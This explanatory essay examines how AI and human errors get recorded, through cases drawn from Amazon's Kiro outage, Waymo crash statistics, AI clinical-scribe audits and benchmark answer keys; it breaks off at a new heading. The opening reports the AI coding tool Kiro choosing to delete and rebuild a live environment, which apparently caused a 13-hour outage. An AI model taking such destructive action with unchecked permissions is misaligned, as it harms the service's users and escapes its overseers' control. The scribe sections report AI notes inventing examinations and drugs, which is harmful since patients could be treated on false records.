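Whether an error is recorded as an AI error or a human error can depend on which one is blamed, as the December 2025 outage of Amazon's cost-tracking service shows. The fullest account, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, draws on four people familiar with the matter. They said the 13-hour interruption came after Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, chose to delete and rebuild the environment.

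Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. The engineers who let Kiro make the changes didn't need a second person's approval, as they normally would, so the AI's work seems to have been checked less than a person's usually is. A senior employee said that engineers had let an AI resolve a problem without intervening in at least two recent outages, including this one, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

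Amazon blamed user error for the December outage and called the AI's involvement a coincidence. It said Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The outage affected one service in one of the company's two regions in mainland China, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Amazon later called the claim that the second outage had affected its cloud business "entirely false". After the December outage, the company made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

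Amazon has a good argument about the safeguard, because Kiro presumably couldn't have deleted anything if the engineer's permissions had been narrower. But the deletion may still have been a mistake, since a careful engineer with the same permissions might have chosen a repair that kept the service running. Amazon never released its internal report on the outage, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so outsiders can't judge whether Kiro's choice was reasonable given its instructions.

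Amazon's 13-hour outage counts as an AI error if it is assigned to whoever or whatever took the damaging action, but as a human error if it is assigned to whoever left the safeguard open. The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged harm in which an AI system is implicated, so it lists the outage as an AI incident. If Amazon's internal tally follows its public statements, the outage is recorded there as a human error.

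A company that blames people for every permission failure will hardly ever record one as an AI error, because people set the permissions of AI tools. A database that includes every event involving AI has the opposite bias, because it will count some in which a person's mistake mattered far more than the tool's.

One way to test whether an error was attributed fairly is to imagine a different worker making it. Suppose a junior engineer had deleted the environment through the same overly broad permissions. Amazon should record the actual outage as Kiro's error if it would have recorded the deletion as the engineer's, but it can fairly clear Kiro if it would have blamed the access controls instead.

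It is often unclear who or what acted. Kumar and colleagues marked this as debatable in 113 of their 487 records (23%). Of the events they attributed to an AI agent's own action, 33% involved real harm. Reassigning the debatable records could lower that share to 27% or raise it to 42%.

### Which AI errors are over-recorded?

Incident databases and company filings show which AI errors become public, but they contain no comparable set of human errors. Any comparison of how completely AI and human errors are recorded is therefore partly inference.

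The inference is strongest for sudden, visible failures of a system acting on its own, such as a driverless taxi running over a cat or an agent deleting a company's data. Public sources probably over-record these failures because they leave logs and make news, and because AI incident databases exist to collect them. When a person does the same thing, it usually gets at most an entry in an employer's private file. Inside a company the difference may be much smaller, because a serious outage is investigated whoever caused it.

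Plausible AI mistakes are probably under-recorded as AI errors when a person has approved the work. The evidence comes from interviews, a survey and disputes over blame, which are weaker than direct measurement. People also quietly fix one another's mistakes, so AI errors are recorded less completely than human errors only if reviewers miss them more often, report them less often or blame the user for them. How often each of these happens will differ between workplaces.

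When harm is spread thinly over many people, either AI or human errors could be the better recorded. Public databases and company filings miss most of this harm when AI causes it, but a loan officer who quietly turns down applicants from certain postcodes may leave no usable record either. An auditor with access to a credit-scoring model can run thousands of invented applications through it, changing only the postcode, and nobody can do that with the loan officer's past decisions. If auditors do this regularly, the AI's bias will be better recorded than the loan officer's.

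## What happens to the road-safety comparison when reporting is made equal?

Researchers have studied unequal recording more closely in driving than in any other job that both AI and people do. There are large public records for both kinds of driver, and exposure for both can be measured in miles driven. But the crash record for automated cars includes scrapes that almost no human driver would report.

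### Two crash records

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025 the order set almost no minimum severity for a reportable crash. Companies had to report any impact on a public road that caused or allegedly caused any injury or property damage, if the automation had been on in the 30 seconds before the crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes one reported incident in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

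Operators have both the means and a motive to report. Their vehicles' sensors and company procedures detect almost every contact, according to *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), a study by Waymo's own researchers. A company that fails to report risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

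For human drivers, the usual record is the police report. Drivers generally have to report a crash only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds a set amount, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. Many don't report even then, sometimes to keep their insurance premiums down. Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of the study by Teoh and colleagues. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by US car insurers.)

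Kusano and colleagues cite more detailed estimates from NHTSA that police never hear of 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone, so the capture probability of the police record is about 40% for damage-only crashes and 68% for injury crashes. These figures are uncertain. An older study that recorded people's driving with cameras and sensors put the unreported share of damage-only crashes at 84%.

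NHTSA raised the order's reporting threshold on 16 June 2025. Operators now have to report a crash that damages only property if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that, they have to report it only if their vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. They must still report any crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian or cyclist.

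This brings the two records closer but doesn't make them equal. Companies still report more reliably than private drivers do, and a light knock to an expensive sensor can cause more than $1,000 in damage. The amendment also makes trends harder to read, because the record no longer includes minor crashes in which another driver hits a robotaxi but still includes those in which the robotaxi hits something. Reports from after June 2025 could therefore show fewer crashes than earlier ones, and a larger share in which the robotaxi hit something, even if nobody's driving had changed.

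### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS tried to narrow the operators' record to crashes a human driver would have reported. They began with 1,692 reports filed under the order between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates, because companies filed updates and sometimes two companies reported the same crash. Removing these left 977 incidents.

They then removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They also removed two whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge. That left 736 crashes involving vehicles from several companies, some with a safety driver on board and some without.

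The researchers read the company's description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the vehicle had no costly sensors or company name on its side. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain by someone who then left the scene usually did not. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed any disagreements.

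They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79. If both groups are counted as serious enough to report, they make up 22% of the 736 crashes. The question accounts for both the lower reporting threshold for operators and people's habit of not reporting crashes even when they should.

Calculating a crash rate requires mileage, and Waymo is the only one of these companies that publishes it in enough detail. Its cars had 64 of the reportable crashes over about 50 million miles without a human driver, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

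Without the reasonable-person test, the comparison would have given the opposite result. Before the researchers applied it, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample, or 7.45 per million miles, which is 83% higher than the human figure of 4.06. The error would have been larger still if the researchers had not already removed duplicates and non-crashes.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes were reportable. For Waymo's rate to match the human one, about 203 of the 372 crashes would have had to be reportable, over three times as many as the researchers counted. If they had left out the 39 "maybes" and counted only the 25 crashes they were confident about, Waymo's rate would have been 88% lower than the human one.

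### Four cities, four results

| Area | Reportable Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

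The Austin result provides almost no evidence about safety because it is based on only two crashes. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than human drivers' rate, and with one more it would have been 55% higher.

In San Francisco, the choice of comparison area explains much of the modest result. Waymo's cars drove roughly within the city, but the human figure covers a much wider area that includes Oakland. Kusano and colleagues give a human rate of 5.86 police-reported crashes per million miles for San Francisco County alone, based on passenger vehicles in 2022. Waymo's rate of 1.56 is 73% lower than that, compared with 35% lower than the wider-area figure. The official mileage for the wider area also rose by 29% between 2023 and 2024, which lowers the calculated human crash rate. Teoh and colleagues suspect the increase may be a data error.

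### Tows, empty cars and company narratives

Even with equal reporting thresholds, the same entry can mean different things in the two records. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined this by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and so can include every operator. It compared 828 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. It also used a larger set of 2,450 incidents, running into 2026, to check the operators' data. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the operators' descriptions into the categories used for human crashes.

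Researchers often treat a tow as a sign of a serious crash, but companies have an automated vehicle towed whenever it can't resume driving by itself, for instance after a knock to a sensor. In the larger set, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle was towed in 159. Damage is unlikely to explain this difference, because the automated vehicle was usually standing still when another car hit it.

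Treating every tow as serious distorts the comparison. By that measure, the share of serious crashes that involved reversing was about ten times as large for automated vehicles as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained. The 2025 amendment doesn't fix this, because operators must still report every crash that ends in a tow.

Robotaxis also drive many miles empty, while a human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt. In Jang's comparison, someone was injured in 28.1% of 167 driverless crashes and 65.6% of crashes with human drivers, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. When Jang left out empty vehicles, the driverless figure rose to 43.8% and the gap shrank to 21.8 points. Empty vehicles therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

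Whether to correct for empty cars depends on whether the comparison is meant to measure how well the system drives or how many people get hurt. Empty cars make the system look like a better driver than it is, but they also mean fewer people get hurt, which Teoh and colleagues note may be a real benefit. That benefit would shrink or disappear if robotaxis added enough traffic to the roads.

A harder problem is that the companies write the descriptions that researchers use to judge each crash. Jang found 512 crashes for which a separate field in the report named a police agency. The AI model classified 240 of these as not serious enough to report to the police, and in 237 of those (46% of the 512) the description didn't mention the police. The recorded points of contact also showed that the automated vehicle did the hitting in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them, which Jang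 blames on the operators' wording.

The IIHS data have a similar gap. The companies' reports noted police involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers had judged not reportable, 42% of the "maybes" and 68% of the clear cases. Most of the 736 crashes were in the "not reportable" group, so these percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 crashes overall, more than the 159 the researchers counted. Teoh and colleagues take the percentages as a sign that they counted too many crashes, if anything, because police were not involved in many of those they included, but this does not account for the police-involved crashes they excluded.

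If the 16% also holds for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 49 of the 308 crashes that the researchers left out. Adding them gives 113 crashes, or about 2.3 per million miles, which is still 44% below the human rate. This comparison is probably too harsh on Waymo, since police may come to a minor crash because a robotaxi is blocking the road. The result suggests that gaps in the descriptions could exaggerate Waymo's advantage, but not that they account for all of it.

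### Cummings against Waymo's researchers

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former safety adviser at NHTSA, has published much less favourable figures. In a 2024 paper, she compared all the crashes Waymo reported in California in 2021 and 2022, including those with safety drivers, to the national rate of police-reported crashes. She concluded that Waymo's crash rate was about four times that of human drivers.

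Kusano and colleagues (2023, later revised) object that this counts any contact for driverless cars but only crashes serious enough for a police report for human drivers. Waymo had warned against the same comparison in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), before Cummings made it. Kusano and colleagues also object that Cummings did not account for unreported human crashes, and that a national average crash rate is too low for San Francisco. The table uses their figures for Waymo's first 1.76 million driverless miles in the city to show how much the choice of records affects the comparison.

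| Waymo crashes counted | Human crashes counted | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Waymo ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reported contacts | Police-reported, national | 16.5 | 4.10 | 4.0 |
| All reported contacts | Police-reported in San Francisco, raised to allow for unreported crashes | 16.5 | 10.5 | 1.6 |
| Contacts that changed a vehicle's speed by at least 1 mph | Police-reported in San Francisco, raised to allow for unreported crashes | 8.0 | 10.5 | 0.8 |
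| All reported contacts, including while parked | Contacts found by sensors in San Francisco ride-hailing cars | 19.4 | 64.9 | 0.3 |
| Police-reported | Police-reported in San Francisco | 1.7 | 5.86 | 0.3 |

Over the same miles in the same city, Waymo's cars look four times worse than human drivers or about 70% better, depending on which records are compared. The first row is the least defensible because it counts different things for Waymo and for humans. The last row uses the same kind of record for both, but it rests on only three Waymo crashes. Across all of Waymo's cities, the same method gave Waymo a rate 55% below the human rate.

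The middle rows are less certain than they look. The sensor study counted some kerb strikes that did no damage, which inflates the human rate. The allowance for unreported crashes is a national figure and may be too small for California, whose police records contain unusually few damage-only crashes. Kusano and colleagues call the evidence on minor crashes inconclusive.

Cummings's later study had a similar problem with thresholds. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) reports that the study found 224 crashes per 100 million miles for average human drivers, about 1,000 for Waymo and nearly 1,400 for drivers for services such as Uber and Lyft. Cummings concluded that Waymo was at best on a par with these rideshare drivers, whom she described as four to six times more dangerous than average.

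Differences in how human drivers' crashes get recorded probably explain part of the variation in their crash rates. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used crash figures that California's utilities regulator had collected for Uber drivers in San Francisco. Kusano and colleagues put the rate from those figures at 15.5 crashes per million miles, and presume that the regulator's threshold was close to any damage at all. The human crash rate in San Francisco is 5.86 per million miles in police records, 15.5 in the regulator's figures and 64.9 in sensor data. The drivers and years differ, but an elevenfold range is hard to explain by driving alone.

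Ride-hailing drivers are therefore a fairer comparison for Waymo than the average driver in police records. In Cummings's figures, Waymo crashed almost 30% less often than ride-hailing drivers, though Cummings did not consider the differences statistically significant. Chen and Shladover found a smaller gap of 9%, also without a statistical test.

The two sides also calculate rates differently. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. An operator's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the matching human figure is the number of crashed vehicles. Waymo illustrates the difference with national figures for 2022, when police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

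Cummings's human figure, equal to 2.24 per million miles, appears to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. The national rate on ordinary streets in the table above is 4.10 crashed vehicles per million miles, or about 2.3 crashes at the average of 1.8 vehicles per crash. If Cummings's figure does count crashes, counting vehicles instead would cut Waymo's apparent rate from about 4.5 times the human rate to 2.5 times. Also allowing for the half of human crashes that go unreported would reduce it to roughly 1.2 times, even though Waymo's total would still include trivial contacts.

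Cummings's second criticism, which doesn't depend on these rates, concerns rear-end crashes. According to Land Line, other vehicles had struck the automated car from behind in nearly half of the study's more than 200 crashes, about twice the share for human drivers. Cummings attributes many of these crashes to "phantom braking", in which the car stops abruptly for something that isn't there.

A high share is not enough to show this, because if a car rarely hits anything, a large share of its crashes will be ones in which others hit it. Teoh and colleagues found that other cars rear-ended Waymo's driverless cars 40% less often per mile than they did human-driven cars. But that result comes from 13 crashes and is compatible with no difference. Phantom braking could still be a real fault, and the operators' detailed reports are useful for finding such faults even where they are misleading about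 crash rates.

### Waymo's own figures

Much of the research in Waymo's favour comes from the company itself. Everyone who wrote the study by Kusano and colleagues worked there, and Waymo also publishes regular updates on its website. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that, compared with average human drivers in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Of the crashes it reported that didn't involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41% changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

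Waymo publishes the underlying files, so others can repeat its calculations. The IIHS study is a partial check. Outsiders chose the method and judged the crashes, but they still relied on Waymo's mileage and descriptions. Two of its researchers had also worked with staff from Waymo, Cruise (a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors) and the reinsurer Swiss Re on *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a guide to such comparisons. Waymo would have had to overstate its miles about threefold to produce the IIHS result by misreporting mileage alone.

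The two teams handled injury crashes differently but found nearly the same relative difference between Waymo and human drivers. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from Waymo's count and left the human count unchanged. It found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for people, making Waymo's rate 81% lower. For its own cars, Waymo counts every crash with an alleged injury. It raises the human figure to allow for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which results in rates of 0.67 for Waymo and 3.77 for people. Both rates are around two and a half times as high as in the IIHS study, so the ratio barely changes.

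Waymo's result doesn't depend much on its correction for unreported injuries either. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The airbag figure helps test whether empty cars explain the reduction in injuries, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. If empty cars explained most of it, the reduction in airbag crashes should have been much smaller, but the two reductions are the same. Waymo also doesn't correct the airbag comparison for unreported human crashes, which probably puts its cars at a disadvantage.

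The figure for serious injuries implies that Waymo had about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. This may overstate the difference, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only once it has the police report, and some recent cases may be missing. For deaths, Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion. Human drivers would have been involved in about one fatal crash over the 50 million miles of the IIHS study, so Waymo's total of zero is weak evidence of a lower death rate.

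### Insurance claims

Liability claims avoid much of the difference in reporting rules, because a claim is recorded when someone else asks for money for damage or an injury, whether or not a human was driving. Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over about 25 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Newer cars explain little of the difference, since Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment.

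An earlier study by the same group covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property claims and no injury claims. It included only claims that had led to a payment or probably would. These claims roughly measure the crashes a driver was responsible for, and leave out those where a robotaxi was simply in another driver's way. A system that often braked without reason could cause crashes that mostly led to claims against other people.

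This record isn't perfectly even either. Two private drivers may settle a dented bumper in cash, while a driver whose car is hit by a robotaxi will probably claim from the company. That would make Waymo look worse than it is. But if Waymo paid for small damage without involving its insurer, it would look better than it is.

### What is still unequal

The largest remaining gap is in mileage data. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues write in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that the Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and that to their knowledge only Waymo has released both in a form that researchers can combine. An operator with a poor record has little reason to do the same. Teoh and colleagues judged 41 crashes of Cruise cars operating without a driver to be reportable, but could not say whether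 that was many or few for the distance driven.

Limited evidence suggests that Cruise's driverless cars had a crash rate well above that of human drivers. Chen and Shladover calculated the rate using the roughly 750,000 driverless miles that Cruise had reported to California. The finding that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers therefore can't be extended to other companies' cars.

The reasonable-person test also depends on judgement. Jang's AI model applied a written version of the test to a similar set of crashes and classed 26.8% as reportable, compared with the IIHS researchers' 21.6%. If the number of reportable Waymo crashes rose in the same proportion, Waymo's advantage would fall from 68% to about 61%.

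Reading every description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow, but the model is not yet a reliable replacement. Jang tested it by changing details in the descriptions that should not have affected the answer, such as the company's name. The model changed its answer in about 18% of these trials.

Differences in roads and conditions are harder to remove. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo's cars first drove in areas of San Francisco with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, they spent more time in dense districts, where a typical human driver's crash rate was over 30% above that average. A comparison with the whole county would have overstated Waymo's relative safety at first and understated it later. Waymo now adjusts for location, but the IIHS study does not.

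Neither adjusts for time of day. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, and 41% of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at night than human drivers do, they are being compared with people who drive in less risky conditions.

The published comparisons leave out some kinds of driving. They exclude freeways, where Waymo has so far driven few miles, although Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) have calculated human freeway crash rates to use once Waymo has driven enough. None of Waymo's current cities gets much snow, so these crash records can't show how its cars would compare with human drivers in a northern winter.

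## What happens when AI and human work is checked by the same standard?

Crash researchers have to make two existing records comparable, but researchers who study clinical notes can design a better comparison. They can record a consultation, have an AI system and a clinician each write a note from the recording, and ask the same reviewers to check both notes. The AI systems, known as ambient scribes, listen to a consultation and draft a note, which the clinician is supposed to correct and sign.

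The outcome still depends on the review standard, and one audit of AI notes measured how much.

### One set of notes, four review standards

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) reports an audit of 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from the same 142 consultations. Most of the consultations were mock or simulated visits to British and American doctors, and the researchers wrote 40 of them themselves. The study comes from Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, but none of the scribes is a Composo product, and the researchers used no Composo product to count the errors.

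AI models did most of the checking. One model read each note twelve times, eleven of them each for a particular kind of mistake and once for anything else, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, with instructions to reject it if they could defend the note at all, and a third model settled disagreements. This panel upheld 618 findings, about one in ten. Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) had at least one upheld finding.

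Some of the mistakes could hurt a patient. One scribe replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Two scribes recorded physical examination findings for telephone consultations.

Fox and colleagues then changed the reviewer's instruction for a sample of 115 notes with 1,295 possible errors. They asked the reviewer to uphold a finding if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, notes and transcripts stayed the same.

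| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | Lenient towards findings | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction alone multiplied the number of errors found by eight and a half. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5.

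The reviewer with the second instruction upheld all 134 findings that the strict panel had upheld in this sample, and 889 others. Many of the additional findings concerned good practice. For example, the panel upheld 4.3% of complaints that text was under the wrong heading, while the reviewer upheld 88.5%.

Neither rate is the true one. In blind tests, a physician among the authors judged 20 of 21 upheld findings to be real errors, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. But the two also judged all 13 of the rejected findings they saw to be real, so they accepted all but one of the 46 items. The strict panel may throw out many real errors, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a possible mistake.

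Fox and colleagues cite a similar result from a company that makes documentation software. The share of AI notes that were flagged fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when Vachhani and colleagues (2026) accepted reasonable clinical inferences as supported by the conversation.

A hospital could easily apply two standards without meaning to. If it counted anything a reviewer would want corrected in AI notes, but only indefensible mistakes in clinicians' notes, 96.5% of the AI's notes could appear to contain errors, compared with 27.8% of the clinicians', even if the notes were equally good.

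Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes for comparison, so their 31.3% figure can't show whether AI scribes are better or worse than clinicians. The figure may also be too high for scribes connected to a patient's record, which would supply details such as name and sex. It falls to 24.8% when invented identities and dates are excluded.

### AI notes and clinicians' notes side by side

Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, compared notes by an AI scribe with notes by physicians for 97 real outpatient visits in five specialties. The physicians had not been at the visits and worked from the same recordings and transcripts as the AI. Two reviewers from the relevant specialty scored each note without being told who had written it, a sensible precaution because reviewers may judge the same note differently if they know its author.

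The reviewers reported hallucinations (invented content) in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. They rated the physicians' notes slightly more accurate (4.13 versus 3.98 out of 5). The AI notes were more thorough, and reviewers preferred them more often (47% versus 39%).

The lead author worked at Suki, the company that makes the scribe, and according to Fox and colleagues all the authors disclosed ties to it. That makes the unfavourable hallucination result more credible, because a vendor has little reason to exaggerate its own product's faults. The study is also limited because only one physician per specialty wrote the comparison notes, so the 20% figure reflects the notes of just five physicians. The AI notes date from October 2024, and scribes have probably improved since.

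The match between this 31% and the 31.3% from Fox and colleagues is a coincidence. Palm and colleagues asked reviewers one yes-or-no question about invented content, while the later audit also counted omissions, wrong doses and other mistakes.

In another, larger vendor study, Bergman and colleagues (2026) compared an AI scribe's notes with clinicians' notes on 385 paired consultations across five countries. All the researchers were affiliated with the scribe's vendor. According to Fox and colleagues' description of the preprint, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the automated reviewer may have raised many false flags.

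Bergman and colleagues applied both methods to both the AI and human notes, so each AI figure can be compared with a human figure produced in the same way. Comparing the 24.4% with a rate that unaided clinicians found in human notes would bias the comparison against the AI by a factor of nearly four.

In the study least favourable to AI, Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration recorded five standardised primary care visits and had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from the audio. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing the source of each, using a modified version of the PDQI-9, a questionnaire about the quality of clinical notes. The human notes scored higher for all five visits, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). For one visit, the gap reached 23 points on a 50-point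 scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).

The recordings were difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors, two of the five visits included speakers with accents, one had background noise, and in one both people wore masks. But the human note-takers worked from the same audio, so trouble with such audio is a real weakness of the AI scribes if ordinary consultations sound like that.

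Closer scrutiny can't explain the AI's worse results in these two studies, because the same blinded reviewers asked the same questions about both sets of notes. When a hospital suspects that its records are unfair to an AI system, checking AI and human work equally may show that the system really is worse.

### Which human notes?

Two smaller studies favour AI. *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* compared AI notes from 49 encounters at Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa with the notes clinicians wrote by hand at the time. Assessors checked both sets against the same list of errors, graded by severity, and the AI notes did better. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial, 18 AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 for quality, against 34.6 for the clinicians' notes on the same appointments. The clinicians' notes scored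 slightly higher on accuracy, at 4.83 out of 5 against 4.67.

The human notes in these two studies came from ordinary clinical work. Palm's and Reddy's teams had clinicians write notes for the study, with a recording to listen to and no patient waiting. People probably write better notes under those conditions, which could explain why humans did better in the studies with specially written notes and worse in the others. But the studies also differ in their scribes, patients and reviewers, and the two that favour AI are small.

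A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI scribe needs to know how the scribe's notes compare with those its own staff write on a busy afternoon. A comparison with a clinician's best work would instead show whether AI can match what people are capable of.

Using clinicians' ordinary notes creates another problem if reviewers check them against a recording. If a clinician sees a rash and writes it down without describing it aloud, the entry is correct, but a reviewer with only the recording may call it invented. The AI scribe works only from audio, so it can't make a correct entry of this kind. Palm's and Reddy's teams avoided the problem by giving both the clinicians and the AI only the recording, but the clinicians then lacked some of the information they would normally have.

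### How an equal standard can favour one side

Even when reviewers treat both sides identically, they can catch one side's errors more often than the other's, because the two make different kinds of mistake. The strict panel in the audit by Fox and colleagues upheld 24.6% of possible fabrications but only 6.1% of possible omissions. A reviewer can confirm a fabrication by searching the transcript, but has to decide whether a missing fact was important enough to include. (AI reviewers are also poor at noticing omissions in the first place.)

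Suppose a set of AI notes contains 30 fabrications and 20 omissions, and a set of clinicians' notes contains 10 fabrications and 60 omissions. The AI has made 50 errors and the clinicians 70. If the panel upheld each kind of error at the rates above, it would record about 9 errors for the AI and 6 for the clinicians, which reverses the ranking. The example shows how the reversal can happen but not how large the effect is likely to be, because the rates are shares of possible errors, some of which were spurious. The assumed mix of errors is plausible, since Palm and colleagues found AI notes more thorough than physicians' notes but more prone to fabrication.

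Something similar happened with the three scribes. Under the strict standard, the share of possible errors that the panel upheld was about 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the more inclusive instruction, that ratio fell to 1.2, and the two worse scribes switched ranks. All three scribes had the same reviewers both times.

Checking AI and human work by the same standard removes one source of unfairness, but it doesn't guarantee that AI and human errors are equally likely to be recorded. A comparison deserves more trust if it gives the same ranking under both a strict and an inclusive standard than if it was made under only one.

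### When the human's work is the answer key

Many tests of AI treat a person's answer as correct and count every departure from it as an AI error. The measured human error rate is then zero by definition, however many mistakes the person made.

In the earlier example, people make 100 errors on 1,000 tasks and the AI makes 60. If each task has a yes-or-no answer and the two sides' mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 6 tasks. The AI's errors on those tasks go unrecorded because its answers match the human answers used as the key. The AI is marked wrong for its other 54 errors and also on the 94 tasks where it was right and the person was wrong.

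The AI's recorded error rate is then 14.8%, more than twice its true rate of 6%, and nearly two-thirds of the recorded errors are the person's mistakes. A perfect AI would have a recorded error rate of 10%, while an AI that learned to copy every human mistake would have a rate of zero.

Palm and colleagues called their physicians' notes "Gold" notes but had reviewers check them too. The reviewers found hallucinations in 20% of them. If the researchers had used these notes as the answer key, they would have missed those hallucinations and might have marked down an AI scribe for correctly leaving out the invented content.

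Researchers can measure how well an answer key matches what people would say. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 questions from each of nine AI benchmarks (sets of test questions with official answers) and put them to 117 people recruited online. On average, participants agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time. Agreement was highest on simple ethical questions, at 88%. It was 45% on questions about whether a remark was supportive, below the 50% expected from guessing.

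One of the remarks was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." Participants gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive, but the official answer was "unsupportive".

An AI that matched the participants' average would have a recorded error rate of about 30% on these benchmarks. A reader who saw only that figure might assume that people would get nearly everything right. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective subjects such as morality and humour, where disagreeing with the answer key may not be an error, so the figure is weak evidence about answer keys in arithmetic or programming.

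Some workplace tests use human work more loosely, as a level for AI to reach. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is judged at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

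This test is fairer to AI than an exact answer key, because a different but equally good result passes. A flaw in the professional's work even makes the test easier for the AI to pass. But the professional still can't fail, and the headline figure doesn't measure how often a second professional would match the first.

That second professional would score below 100%. If two people are equally good on average and a judge compares their work on many projects, each will match or beat the other about half the time, or more often if there are ties. A score of 41.3% may therefore be much closer to an ordinary freelancer's than it looks. The professionals in the index may also be better than average, in which case an ordinary freelancer would score even lower. To find out, someone would have to give the same projects to more freelancers and have judges assess their work the same way.

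### When physicians disagree about what an error is

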